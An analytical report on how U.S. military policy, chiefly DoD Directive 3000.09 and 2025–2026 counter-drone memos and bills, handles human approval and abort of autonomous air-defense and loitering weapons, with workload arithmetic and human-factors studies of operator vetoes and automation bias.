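Recallable interceptors give the operator more time to decide. Roadrunner, a jet-powered drone made by Anduril, takes off vertically and can fly back and land if the operator decides not to attack. Suppose an unknown drone is 5 km from a base and approaching at 50 meters per second, and an interceptor flies at 100 meters per second. If the interceptor launches at once, they meet after 33 seconds, 3.3 km from the base. If the operator spends 30 seconds deciding before launch, they meet 2.3 km from the base. With a recallable interceptor, the operator can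 launch at once and decide during the flight, so the interceptor can still meet the drone a kilometer farther out. If the interceptor carries a camera, the operator also gets a closer look at the target before deciding.

The operator then has to send the recall in time, over a radio link that an enemy may be jamming. As with loitering munitions, somebody must decide in advance whether an interceptor that loses contact attacks or turns back. A returning interceptor is also one more small, fast object that the defenders have to recognize as their own.

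### Thirty drones in ninety seconds

Suppose that 30 drones reach a base over 90 seconds, one every 3 seconds, and that a single operator needs 6 seconds to approve each engagement. The operator can approve 15 engagements in that time. If the system cannot fire without approval, the other 15 drones fly on to their targets. If each approved engagement succeeds 80 percent of the time, the defenders destroy 12 drones on average and 18 get through. A second shot at the three they missed would take more of the operator's time.

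Earlier detection has a limited benefit. If each drone appears on the screen 30 seconds before the deadline for approving an engagement, the operator can keep working after the last drone appears and approves 19 engagements instead of 15. An operator who takes the drones in order approves the first nine in time, but is then 30 seconds behind and misses the deadline for every second drone after that. A newer or more dangerous drone may wait behind a harmless one, unless the software reorders the queue.

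Two operators would have exactly enough time to approve all 30, as long as they never look at the same drone and no decision takes longer than 6 seconds. With a veto instead, the system could engage every drone if the weapons kept up, but one operator would still examine only 15 in those 90 seconds, and the system would fire on the other 15 unexamined. Recallable interceptors have the same limit, because the base could launch 30 at once but one operator would have to decide on all 30 recalls.

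The operator can save time by approving more with each decision.

| What the operator approves | Decisions needed | Operator's time during the raid | What goes unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each target | 30 | 180 s, twice what is available | Nothing that the system fires on, but 15 drones get no answer |
| Six groups of five | 6 | 60 s, at 10 s for each group | Whether every drone belongs in its group |
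| A zone and a period | 1, before the raid | None | Whatever enters the zone afterward |

Approving drones by group lets the operator handle all 30 with 30 seconds to spare. However, each drone gets an average of 2 seconds of attention instead of 6, and probably less, since the operator would look at the group as a whole. If the software groups tracks by similar speed and heading, it will put a friendly drone flying home on the same route into a hostile group, but probably not a helicopter, because it moves differently.

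Operators would do better to approve the obvious cases in groups and the doubtful ones one at a time. Five groups of five would take 50 seconds and five single drones another 30, which fits within the 90 seconds. The software would have to recognize which tracks are doubtful, and it could not rely on a missing IFF reply alone, since many small drones carry no transponder.

With approval by zone, the commander might permit the system to engage anything that flies below 300 meters in a strip north of the base for the next ten minutes. This is close to activating an Aegis doctrine statement. Nobody has to keep up with the raid, so the number of drones stops mattering until the weapons run out. (Directive 3000.09 exempts some supervised weapons for local defense against such attacks from its special senior review.)

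As with a doctrine statement, a short approval is safer than one left active all night. It is also safer to approve an empty firing range than a supply route, where the system would eventually fire on the wrong drone. A limit on the number of engagements would also help. If the commander expects 30 drones and the system has already fired at 40, something is wrong, and the system should go back to requiring approval for each engagement. An operator can still watch and press hold-fire, but would have to notice one wrong target among dozens.

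### At an American base and in a war zone

In a war zone, crews may shoot down a drone under the rules of engagement, which often leave the decision to fire on small drones to a low level of command. An unknown drone there may well be hostile, and a mistake would mostly endanger friendly pilots and the troops below. Over a base in the United States, most unknown drones probably belong to hobbyists or businesses, and many civilian flights use the surrounding airspace.

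U.S. federal law treats a drone as an aircraft, so destroying one is normally a crime. Section 130i of Title 10 makes an exception for the military, covering the "protection of certain facilities and assets from unmanned aircraft", as cited in a Pentagon memo reprinted in Small Wars Journal's *Establishment of Joint Interagency Task Force 401* (2025). A commander in the United States must therefore assess the drone and also establish that section 130i covers the threatened site.

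The Pentagon loosened its domestic counter-drone policy on December 8, 2025. The Department of War fact sheet *C-UAS Policy in the U.S. Homeland* describes guidance that replaced about ten older memos. Commanders may now act beyond the fence line of their base, count unauthorized surveillance as a threat, and weigh the "totality of circumstances". The department wrote that it "intentionally did not provide overly prescriptive engagement criteria", and it gave commanders 60 days to issue procedures for their own installations.

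There is a good case for this discretion, because a drone can cross a fence in seconds and a commander who has to wait until it does may act too late. But surveillance is a much weaker sign of danger at home than in a war, where a drone filming a trench may be directing artillery. A drone filming an American runway may belong to a foreign spy or an aviation enthusiast, and the two can look the same on a screen. Because Washington provides few criteria, local procedures have to determine whether an operator may jam such a drone, shoot it down or only look for its pilot.

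In November 2026, the departments of Defense, Transportation, Homeland Security, Energy and Justice signed an agreement on testing and deploying counter-drone systems. According to Vincent, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) will assess the safety of proposed systems and can restrict airspace if it thinks more protection is needed. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the military had shown on the southern border that lasers can operate safely alongside civilian aviation. The departments have not published the agreement's text, and the announcement includes no test results to support Hegseth's statement.

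### When refusing a request becomes a "risk of inaction"

Two Pentagon memos in the autumn of 2026 put pressure on the officials who approve counter-drone equipment. Hegseth signed the first on September 28. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits*, reports that it requires them to treat delays as operational risks. Under the memo:

- Officials who deny a request must write down why and send the explanation to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which leads the Pentagon's counter-drone work.
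- If officials haven't acted within 30 days, the requester notifies the secretary's office.
- Lawyers should generally finish reviewing a weapon within 10 days of receiving the necessary information.
- The services may not repeat a safety review of the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk.

These details come from *Pentagon Orders Faster Counter-Drone Approvals to Defend US Airspace* (2026), a summary of the department's release.

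A "corrected copy" of the guidance, dated November 5, followed. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports that officials must record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force. The small corrections removed references to a deputy general counsel and routed completed legal reviews through the task force's legal adviser.

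Both memos concern requests to buy, approve and field equipment, and neither counts an operator's refusal to fire as a "risk of inaction". According to its summary, the first memo leaves the rules for operational use unchanged, including those under section 130i, so an operator at a base needs the same authority to shoot down a drone as before.

The memos could still affect how well operators can abort an engagement, because someone can insist on a better hold-fire control or a clearer display during approval. Slow paperwork can leave a base undefended, and repeating an identical test adds little. But the memos make refusing more burdensome than approving. An official who refuses has to give a reason and report it, while published accounts mention no similar reporting requirement for an official who approves a system that later brings down the wrong aircraft. Much also depends on how reviewers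 interpret "same use". A jammer that caused no trouble at a desert range could interfere with airliners near a city airport, and the earlier review would not show that risk.

The annual defense bill before Congress in late 2026 has a section on standards for networked autonomous counter-drone weapons. An operator could stop Phalanx from firing without such a standard because one control stopped one gun. In a network, the radar, command software and interceptors may come from different companies, and several operators may be able to fire on the same track. If one operator relabels a drone as friendly or orders a hold, every weapon on the network, including an interceptor already in the air, has to receive that change and respond to it in the same way.

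## What DoD Directive 3000.09 requires

Any U.S. program office that wants to build a weapon like those described so far must follow Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks approved the current version on January 25, 2023, to replace one from November 2012. The directive is an internal order that binds the armed forces and the department's staff, and the Pentagon can rewrite it without asking Congress. It mostly governs decisions made before a weapon is used, such as how engineers design it, how testers check it and which officials must approve it. Rules of engagement determine who may fire on a given day.

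The directive covers lethal and non-lethal weapons, including guided munitions that can select targets automatically. It excludes mines, unguided munitions, cyber weapons, unarmed drones and munitions that an operator guides by hand. By that wording, it would probably not apply to a small drone that a pilot steers all the way into a tank, but it would apply to the same drone if software finished the dive.

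### Human judgment and the "human in the loop"

The first rule in the policy section is that a weapon's design must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". The directive doesn't define "appropriate".

The 2023 text of the directive defines weapons that can select and engage targets without further action by an operator, and it sets out how officials can approve them. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official in charge of the rewrite, told reporters in 2023 that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023). People often take the directive to mean that a human must approve every attack. In June 2026, a defense official said that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities", according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*,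 but the phrase "in the loop" does not appear in the 2023 text.

Aegis in auto-special and Patriot in automatic mode can fire without a person approving the individual shot, so the defense official's "always" is too strong. The official may have been describing how U.S. forces usually operate.

People can also exercise judgment before a target appears, as a captain does by approving an Aegis doctrine statement. The directive sets no limit on how long such an approval can last.

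### When a weapon has to stop or ask

The directive requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to complete engagements within a time frame, an area and other limits that match what the commander and operator intended. A weapon that can't do so must end the engagement or get more input from an operator before continuing, which is the closest the directive comes to an automatic abort.

For example, suppose a commander permits a loitering munition to attack within a two-kilometer square for the next 20 minutes. An operator marks a truck, which then drives out of the square. The munition must break off the attack or request operator input. If its radio link is down, it has to break off. It also has to detect that it has left the square, which is difficult if an enemy is jamming its satellite navigation. The directive addresses this only in general terms, by requiring realistic tests against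 an enemy who takes countermeasures.

This duty gives little protection against a quick mistake. Limits on time and area would not have stopped the missiles that hit the British Tornado in 2003 and the Super Hornet in 2024, because both reached their targets quickly and inside the airspace that the crews firing them were defending. Such limits help more with a weapon that stays active for a long time or strays from its intended area.

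The directive also requires the interface to show operators the system's status and make clear which actions they need to perform and which the system will perform. It must also give trained operators clear procedures for activating and deactivating functions. If Hawley's account of the 2003 Navy F/A-18 shootdown is right, a display built to these rules might have reminded the battalion's director that launchers brought to ready would fire by themselves.

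The directive comes closest to requiring an abort capability in its definition of an operator-supervised autonomous weapon system, whose operators must be able to end engagements before unacceptable damage occurs. The Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, which the directive incorporates, add that people must be able to disengage or deactivate a deployed system that shows unintended behavior. But deactivating a function is different from stopping a missile in flight. The directive sets no latest moment for an abort and doesn't require a wave-off or a destruct command.

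### Why a type of tank is not a target group

The directive distinguishes semi-autonomous from autonomous weapons by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon can use software to find, track and identify possible targets, point them out to an operator, rank the selected targets, time the shot and guide the weapon in its final approach. The operator must keep control over the decision to select individual targets or specific target groups.

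The Department of Defense defines a specific target group as a discrete group of potential targets, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks or flight of enemy aircraft. A general class of targets, such as a particular model of tank, doesn't qualify.

Without that exclusion, nearly any weapon could count as semi-autonomous. An operator could "select" every T-72, a common Soviet-designed tank, and launch a munition to look for them. The operator would have chosen only a description, leaving the munition to choose the individual tanks. A weapon with a large enough library of descriptions could search a whole province and still count as semi-autonomous. An operator who instead selects the four T-72s now parked beside a certain bridge limits the choice to tanks that someone has already found.

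By the same reasoning, Aegis is an autonomous weapon system in auto-special mode. A doctrine statement describes a speed, height and heading rather than selecting a target group, and the system finds whatever matches.

A discrete group of targets can also disperse. In an example from Just Security, a brigade sends a drone swarm against a tank formation that reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier, and the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. The directive doesn't settle whether the swarm may then hunt for the individual tanks.

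One sensible test would be whether anything has tracked the tanks since the operator selected them. If a surveillance drone has followed each tank continuously, the swarm is still attacking the objects the operator selected. A swarm that has only a picture of that model of tank is searching for a type and could attack tanks that were never in the formation.

Missiles that lock on to a target after launch are also difficult to classify. The directive treats them as semi-autonomous if crews use tactics and procedures to make it likely that only the selected targets will be in the seeker's view when it switches on. The classification therefore depends partly on how well the crew knows the area. A radar-homing missile could be semi-autonomous if launched toward the only radar in a valley, but would be autonomous if launched to look for radars along a coast.

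### Two reviews, four exemptions and a waiver

Unless an exemption applies, three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon system before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering at the first review and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment at the second.

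In the first review, officials examine the design and plans. They check, for instance, that the weapon can stay within its time and area limits, that its targeting logic accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets, and that lawyers have completed a preliminary review. By the second review, tests must have covered realistic conditions, somebody must be monitoring for changes in the weapon's data, surroundings and use, and engineers must have demonstrated that they can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behavior.

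For a weapon outside the largest programs, formal development begins after the preliminary design review, so engineers can do a lot of early work before they need senior approval. A prototype needs senior approval before troops use it in operations, because the directive counts that use as fielding.

These weapons are exempt from both reviews:

1. Semi-autonomous weapons, as long as they have no mode that is meant to work autonomously.
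2. Operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend staffed installations or crewed platforms, such as ships, against time-critical attacks or attacks by large numbers at once.
3. Operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend deployed drones and other uncrewed vehicles or vessels.
4. Autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some kinds of jamming.

The last three exemptions apply only to weapons that select materiel (equipment) as their targets. A gun that automatically fired at people climbing a base's fence would need both reviews, even if an operator could stop it.

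To qualify for the defensive exemptions from senior review, a gun or missile must also have a supervising operator who can intervene. Other autonomous weapons may lack an operator abort if the senior officials approve them at both stages.

Weapons exempt from senior review must still meet the directive's rules on design, testing and legal review. A program has to document why it is exempt, and a military service can ask a special working group whether a weapon needs senior review. So the people who want the weapon are usually the first to judge how it should be classified.

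When military need is urgent, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior reviews at the request of one of the officials who conduct them. The waiver covers the approvals and their accompanying checks, but not the rules on human judgment and testing or the services' separate duty to conduct legal reviews.

### New software, new tests and sometimes a new review

If a weapon is changed after its initial operational testing, it must be tested again to ensure that the changes haven't degraded critical safety features. Testers look for new operating states (conditions the system can be in) and for changes in how the system moves between states.

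An update might let a munition that has lost its link resume an attack immediately, when previously it had to circle first. The wave-off command would still work when engineers tested it alone, but the operator would no longer have that time to regain contact and use it. The Pentagon's director of operational testing may order a new operational test of the whole weapon after such a change.

A weapon that has passed senior review needs another review if a later version differs so substantially that it falls outside the original approval. The difference can be in its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures. For example, modifying a gun approved for use against drones so that it can also fire at boats would probably require a new review, but fixing a display fault presumably wouldn't.

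There is no measure of "substantially", which leaves a large middle ground. Testers must also confirm that engineers can rapidly reprogram a weapon's autonomy algorithms on new data. The directive therefore encourages frequent updates and requires a new review when an update goes far enough, without giving the point at which that happens. (Updates that retrain a neural network raise this problem in a sharper form.)

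Weapons that never needed senior review have no original approval to compare changes against. A new version of Aegis software goes through testing but needs senior review only if it takes the system outside its exemption. Combatant commanders, who lead U.S. forces in a region or mission, need specific approval to use or modify a weapon in a way that goes beyond its exemption.

### Where the fielded systems fall

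Because the directive doesn't name any weapons, the classes below are inferences from its definitions and from public descriptions of each system. The Harpy is Israeli and the Operation Spiderweb drone is Ukrainian, so their rows show how the directive would apply if U.S. forces wanted to field them.

| Weapon and setting | Class | Senior review | Abort that the text demands | What stays unclear |
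|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis in auto-special | Operator-supervised autonomous | Exempt when it defends crewed ships | Operators can end an engagement before unacceptable damage | Whether an aircraft with a pilot inside is a materiel target |
| Patriot in automatic mode | Operator-supervised autonomous | Exempt when it defends a staffed base | Same as Aegis | Whether a city counts as an installation |
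| Switchblade 300 with a marked target | Semi-autonomous | Exempt | Controls to deactivate functions, but no wave-off | What happens if the tracker jumps to a similar truck |
| Harpy sent to search for radars | Autonomous | Needed twice | The weapon must end the attack itself if it can't keep to its limits and can't reach an operator | Whether launching it at one known radar makes it semi-autonomous |
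| Spiderweb drone choosing within a marked group | Semi-autonomous | Exempt | Same as Switchblade | How tightly the operator must define the group |
| Phalanx in automatic mode against drones | Operator-supervised autonomous | Exempt on a crewed ship or staffed base | Same as Aegis | Whether one slow drone is a time-critical attack |

Whether a crewed aircraft counts as a materiel target matters most for Aegis and Patriot. If it doesn't, their exemption covers automatic fire at missiles and drones but not at fighters. The more natural reading is probably that it does, since the target is the aircraft, which is equipment no matter who is inside. But under that reading, a weapon that can kill aircrew without anyone approving the shot doesn't need the senior reviews.

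The Switchblade has a wave-off because the Army required it. A service could buy a similar munition without one and still comply with the directive.

Switching modes can change a weapon's class. In Patriot's semi-automatic mode, an operator picks each target and presses the engage button, so the system fits the semi-autonomous definition. In automatic mode, the same radar, missiles and crew make up an autonomous weapon system. Phalanx also changes class between its manual and automatic modes.

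For the senior reviews, however, the directive counts a weapon with both semi-autonomous and autonomous modes as autonomous. A program can't avoid review by promising that crews will normally use the semi-autonomous mode. The directive is less clear about a drone such as Anduril's Altius, which can reportedly carry out a whole mission on its own but is operated under human consent. The semi-autonomous exemption depends on whether a weapon has a mode that is *intended* to work autonomously, so a capability that the Pentagon buys but says it won't use might not count. Commanders would need approval before they could use it later, though an operator might need only a moment to change the setting.

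### What changed from 2012

The 2023 directive keeps most of the structure of the Department of Defense's 2012 version, and Horowitz called it "not a major policy change". But several changes in wording affect what a weapon must do and who must approve it.

| Subject | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on an engagement | Time | Time, area and other relevant limits |
| Specific target group | No definition | A discrete group, not a type |
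| Defensive exemption | Staffed bases and onboard defense of crewed platforms | Adds networked defense and the protection of uncrewed vehicles and vessels |
| Changes to an approved weapon | No separate rule on new senior reviews | New reviews if the changes are substantial |
| Retesting after changes | A regression test, which checks that old functions still work | Suitable tests, with more left to the director of operational testing |
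| Waiver | Could not cover the legal review | No such exception |
| Lost communications | A specific design rule | No specific rule |

Of the changes from the 2012 version, the removal of the communications rule affects loitering munitions most directly. The rule required designers to ensure that, if communications were degraded or lost, a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform would not select and engage any target that an authorized operator had not already selected. For example, the weapon could finish attacking a truck the operator had selected, but could not then select and attack another.

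The 2023 text keeps much of this protection in another form. A munition designed to choose new targets whenever its link fails has an autonomous mode, so it doesn't qualify for the semi-autonomous exemption and needs both senior reviews. Senior officials could also approve weapons that fell outside the 2012 rule, so that rule wasn't an absolute ban.

The 2023 text drops a design requirement that a tester could check by jamming the link and watching what the weapon did. Its definition depends instead on what the weapon's makers intend. If a munition loses its link, loses sight of the marked truck behind some trees and locks on to the next truck, the maker can truthfully say that nobody intended this. The 2012 rule required the designer to prevent it, whereas under the 2023 text it is a failure, and designers must reduce the risk of failures that cause unintended engagements "to acceptable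 levels".

The new exemptions widen the gap. A supervised weapon can now defend a base from elsewhere on a network, or guard an uncrewed vessel far out at sea. Its operator may be able to stop it only over a communications link. If the link fails, nobody can intervene, and the weapon arguably no longer fits the definition on which its exemption depends. The directive doesn't require it to stop firing then. The 2012 rule applied only to semi-autonomous weapons, so it would not have covered this case, but similar wording for supervised weapons would solve the problem.

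### How many weapons have had a senior review

Very little about these senior reviews is public. In 2019, almost seven years after the first directive took effect, a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet needed one, according to Breaking Defense.

One explanation is that every weapon the Pentagon had developed by then was semi-autonomous or fell under a defensive exemption. Another is that programs designed their weapons, or described them, to avoid the process. Breaking Defense reported that advocates and experts expected the 2023 version to make the process easier to use, because it added a flowchart and the working group without imposing major new limits. If they were right, uncertainty about the rules may have discouraged some programs from applying.

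The 2019 statement is weak evidence about the present. According to CSIS, the Pentagon gave its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group $225 million when it set the group up in late 2025, then requested about $54 billion for it in the 2027 budget. Programs on that scale could easily have produced weapons that need review. Just Security knew of no reports that the United States had deployed an offensive fully autonomous weapon, but noted that the department hadn't directly ruled it out. The directive doesn't require the department to publish its approvals, refusals or waivers, so outsiders can't tell whether the rule is working or unused.

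### Vague on purpose

Human Rights Watch (2023) accepted that the Pentagon was serious about having a policy, but called the new directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks of autonomous weapons. It objects partly to what the directive permits. A clearer definition of "appropriate" would not satisfy a critic who thinks machines should not select human targets at all.

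Just Security's narrower complaint is that "appropriate levels of human judgment" has no agreed definition and the limits of a target group are uncertain, so two officials could read the same text and approve different weapons. The directive's definitions have also spread well beyond the Pentagon, and they came up in a February 2026 dispute between the department and the AI company Anthropic over the use of its model Claude in fully autonomous weapons.

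The U.S. government says the flexibility is deliberate. According to Just Security, the U.S. Mission to the United Nations said in a 2016 statement that the right level of human judgment depends on the environment in which a weapon operates. Horowitz told NOTUS that the drafters of the directive's current version meant it to adapt to new technology.

They have a point, because requiring approval of every shot would make Phalanx useless in the few seconds when the Navy needs it, while a rule loose enough for Phalanx would be far too loose for a munition searching a town. But a flexible standard could include worked examples, as tax and safety rules often do. The Pentagon could, for instance, publish its view of the scattered tanks without changing the general phrase. It would lose little flexibility, though adversaries would learn something about how American weapons behave.

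### Treating the targeting chain as the weapon

In the CSIS paper, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that the Pentagon should update the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon system to cover targeting software. The current definition depends on the human's role in targeting, but they say people still read it as describing a drone or a missile. Increasingly, separate software combines the sensor feeds, assigns the targets and chooses what will strike them, and the munition may only fly where that software sends it. Bondar and Mande would count any agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention as an autonomous weapon system, whether it runs on a munition or a server.

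Aegis supports this argument, because its missiles don't choose their own targets and nobody would review an SM-2 without the ship's computers. The 2023 directive refers to networked defense, so it allows for weapons whose parts are in different places. But it excludes systems that aren't weapon systems, and a program office could use that exclusion to keep a targeting network out of the senior reviews.

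CSIS would also cover any agent inside the military whose actions can lead to a kill. That could include software that schedules fuel trucks or summarizes intelligence reports, and three senior officials could not usefully review it all. A limit based on function would be easier to apply. The review would cover software whose output sends a weapon to a target with no further human decision.

Even a wider definition of autonomous weapons would leave out the common arrangement in which software recommends targets and a person approves each one. That whole chain is semi-autonomous and exempt from senior review, however fast the person approves. NOTUS reported that U.S. forces used Claude to help orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war in Iran. If people approved each target, those attacks would be exempt even under the wider definition.

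### The 2026 revision and the bills in Congress

On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days (by September 3) and to review it every year after that. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gives few details about the new text. The update must ensure "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command. It must also follow the memorandum's general policy of removing unnecessary barriers to AI use and making AI systems reliable, robust, steerable and controllable.

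By early December, three months after the deadline, no revised directive had appeared in public reporting. The 2023 text therefore still seems to be in force, unless the Pentagon has replaced it without announcing the change.

The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. That is close to a veto, but corrective action could also come after a mistaken attack. The memorandum does not mention human judgment over the use of force. It requires the government to ensure that no company can disable an AI system the military depends on. A manufacturer's remote off switch would therefore not be an acceptable safeguard, and the military itself would have to control any means of stopping the weapon.

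Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that a rapid update to the directive could endanger U.S. troops and allies. He asked how the department would reduce the risks if the new version sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, told NOTUS that any policy on this technology could be out of date within six months. Both concerns are reasonable. Annual reviews would help with outdated rules, but they would also give the department a yearly chance to loosen them.

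Some senators want to put parts of the policy into law through the annual defense bill for 2027. NOTUS reports that the Senate's version would:

- forbid the military to plan attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment";
- forbid it to let AI decide whether to use a nuclear weapon;
- make some of the directive's testing rules for fully autonomous weapons law;
- require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons and to share details of its AI safety testing with Congress.

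The first item would write the directive's central phrase into law but, as NOTUS points out, would not explain it. The Pentagon could no longer drop the requirement by rewriting its own policy, but it could keep interpreting the phrase much as it does now. The reporting duty is more concrete. The directive does not require the Pentagon to tell Congress about incidents, and a record of mistaken engagements and failed aborts would show whether operators can stop these weapons in practice.

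Senator Mark Kelly, another Arizona Democrat, added a provision meant to keep humans in authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). The provision's effect depends on what "authority" includes. Aegis could no longer use auto-special against crewed aircraft if a person must approve each lethal attack, but very little would change for the ship if a captain's advance approval of a doctrine statement is enough.

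The House Armed Services Committee's version tells the Pentagon to update the directive and consider many of the same issues, but it is less specific and defers more to the department, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. It would still let the Pentagon decide how much human control to require and change that decision later. Congress was still working on the final bill in early December, so the Senate's reporting and testing requirements were not yet law.

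## Whether operators can use the veto they are given

Under Directive 3000.09, operators of a supervised autonomous weapon should be able to end an engagement before it causes unacceptable damage. Testing whether the stop button works is much quicker than finding out whether an operator will press it at the right moment after weeks in which the system made no mistakes.

### Four steps, multiplied

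For a veto to stop a mistaken engagement, the operator has to notice that something is wrong, judge correctly that the engagement should stop, and act in time. The command then has to take effect. The percentages below are invented, and each applies only to cases where the earlier steps succeeded.

| Step | Chance of success | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | 80% | The operator is watching another track |
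| Judge | 80% | The operator takes a missing IFF reply as proof of an enemy |
| Act in time | 70% | The operator is still checking when the missile hits |
| Take effect | 98% | The radio link drops |

*0.80 × 0.80 × 0.70 × 0.98 = 0.44*

In this example, the stop command works 98 percent of the time, but the veto stops only 44 percent of mistaken engagements. A perfect command link would raise that share by about one percentage point, while getting operators to notice 95 percent of errors would raise it by eight.

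### When the steps fail together

Measuring each step in a separate test and multiplying the average success rates can give a misleading answer, because the steps aren't independent. Suppose half of a crew's watches are calm and half are confused. The operator succeeds at each of the first three steps 95 percent of the time on a calm watch and 65 percent on a confused one. The average for each step is 80 percent, which suggests the operator completes all three 51 percent of the time. The actual rate is 86 percent on a calm watch and 27 percent on a confused one.

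Mistaken engagements probably happen mostly on the confused watches, because a broken IFF or missing network link leaves both the software and the operator with wrong or missing information. If nine in ten happen on those watches, the operator completes all three steps in only 33 percent of all mistaken engagements.

Improving one step can also make another harder. An operator who studies a camera image for ten more seconds may make a better judgment but has ten fewer seconds to act.

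Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, identified several causes common to the 2003 Patriot shootdowns. (MANPRINT is the Army's program for fitting equipment to the soldiers who use it.) Designers automated what they could and left the remaining tasks to the crew, with little attention to what those tasks were or whether people could do them. Operational tests showed that the software sometimes misclassified tracks, but crew training and procedures did not account for this. The Army also tended to put inexperienced soldiers in key positions and drill them in routines. A crew prepared this way is less likely to notice a false track, less able to judge it and slower to act.

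### Boredom and panic in Patriot crews

Hawley began investigating in 2004, after Major General Michael Vane, who ran the Army's air defense center, asked how to make crews vigilant at the right time. Hawley recalls that Vane described their work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

Hawley argued that people are poor at watching for rare events over long periods, and that automation often leaves them with less to do and more indicators to watch. Operators who have not been controlling the system take longer to notice a problem and understand it. In Hawley's view, a badly trained crew turns a supervised weapon into "a de facto fully automated system".

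This evidence comes from documents, interviews and watching crews at work, not from a controlled experiment. Hawley had also argued for years before the shootdowns against using the automatic mode freely, so he may have found what he expected. But he had described the same problems in an unpublished 1992 paper, so he did not invent the explanation afterward.

Mistakes recurred in later tests of Patriot software, which also supports Hawley's explanation. Hawley reports that in 2005 and 2006, crews preparing to test software meant to correct the faults of 2003 completed their training events without reaching the performance goals. Army evaluators concluded that using the software required more of operators than the Army's training standard prepared them for.

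Even good training helps little if operators have too little time to decide. Hawley says the crew that shot down the Tornado had less than 10 seconds, while the British inquiry put it at about a minute. The two figures may be measured from different moments. With a minute, a skilled operator could have repeated the IFF challenge and watched the track, but 10 seconds would have been too short to do much more than react by reflex.

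### Consent and veto in a simulator

A fair comparison of consent and veto needs similar people doing the same task under each. Cummings and Mitchell came fairly close in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*. Twelve people, a mix of students and military personnel, each supervised four simulated armed drones on a mission against enemy air defenses, with three people at each of four levels of automation. At the lower three levels, the operator had to arm and fire the weapons. At the highest, the software did both unless the operator vetoed it, an option that appeared up to 30 seconds beforehand.

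Each participant did one session with 7 unexpected events and one with 13. Now and then a chat message removed a target from the list, and an operator who overlooked it could destroy the target anyway. Participants destroyed one cancelled target in the quieter sessions and seven in the busier ones. They had nominally 24 chances to make this mistake in the quieter sessions and 36 in the busier ones, so the error rate rose from about 4 percent to 19 percent. (The real number of chances varied, because some drones never reached the cancelled targets.)

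The level of automation made no statistically significant difference to how often people destroyed cancelled targets. People with the veto did so more often than people at the two middle levels, which Cummings and Mitchell interpret as over-reliance on the software. But people who did everything by hand also did so more often than the middle groups. With only three people at each level, one careless participant could produce either result. The effect of workload has much better support.

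The veto group also tended to score best on questions about what was happening, probably because they had fewer tasks. If that tendency is real, being well informed was not enough for operators to use the veto. They also had to connect a chat message about a cancelled target with the weapon about to fire at it.

The group closest to consent had the worst overall performance in the busier sessions. Its software highlighted future periods of heavy work and suggested schedule changes, and operators put so much effort into rescheduling that they neglected current tasks. This result is a reason to distrust the display rather than consent in general. Cummings and Mitchell also cite two experiments by Ruff and colleagues on supervising up to four drones. Consent produced the best performance in the first experiment but made no difference in the second.

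### Too much trust

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its accuracy justifies. It leads to errors of commission, in which a person follows bad advice, and errors of omission, in which a person does nothing because the machine raised no alarm. Most experiments test errors of commission, but errors of omission are the greater danger under a veto, because the weapon fires if the operator does nothing.

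Cummings and Guerlain, in *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, studied computer advice on redirecting Tomahawk cruise missiles in flight. Sixty-four students used a printed table to choose which missile to send at a newly discovered target, once with a computer's ranking of the candidates and once without. For half of the students, the computer's recommendation was wrong because it could not factor in a piece of intelligence they had received. The ranking sped up decisions but did not make them more accurate overall. Students given a wrong recommendation did significantly worse than those given a correct one (p = 0.024).

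*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports a much larger experiment. In it, 9,000 adults in nine countries decided whether aircraft in ten pictures were friendly or hostile, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. (Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, oversaw the rewrite of Directive 3000.09.) In most rounds, an adviser described as either an AI or a human analyst then gave a recommendation that was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answer.

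People who knew the least about AI changed their answers about 20 percent of the time after receiving AI advice. The rate peaked at 25 percent among people with a moderate background in AI and fell to 16 percent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge can make people overconfident in AI.

However, changing an answer isn't always a mistake, since someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. Participants got an average of 2.65 out of five practice rounds right, barely better than chance. Those with a perfect practice score changed their answers after AI advice 18 percent of the time, compared with over 25 percent for those who got every practice round wrong.

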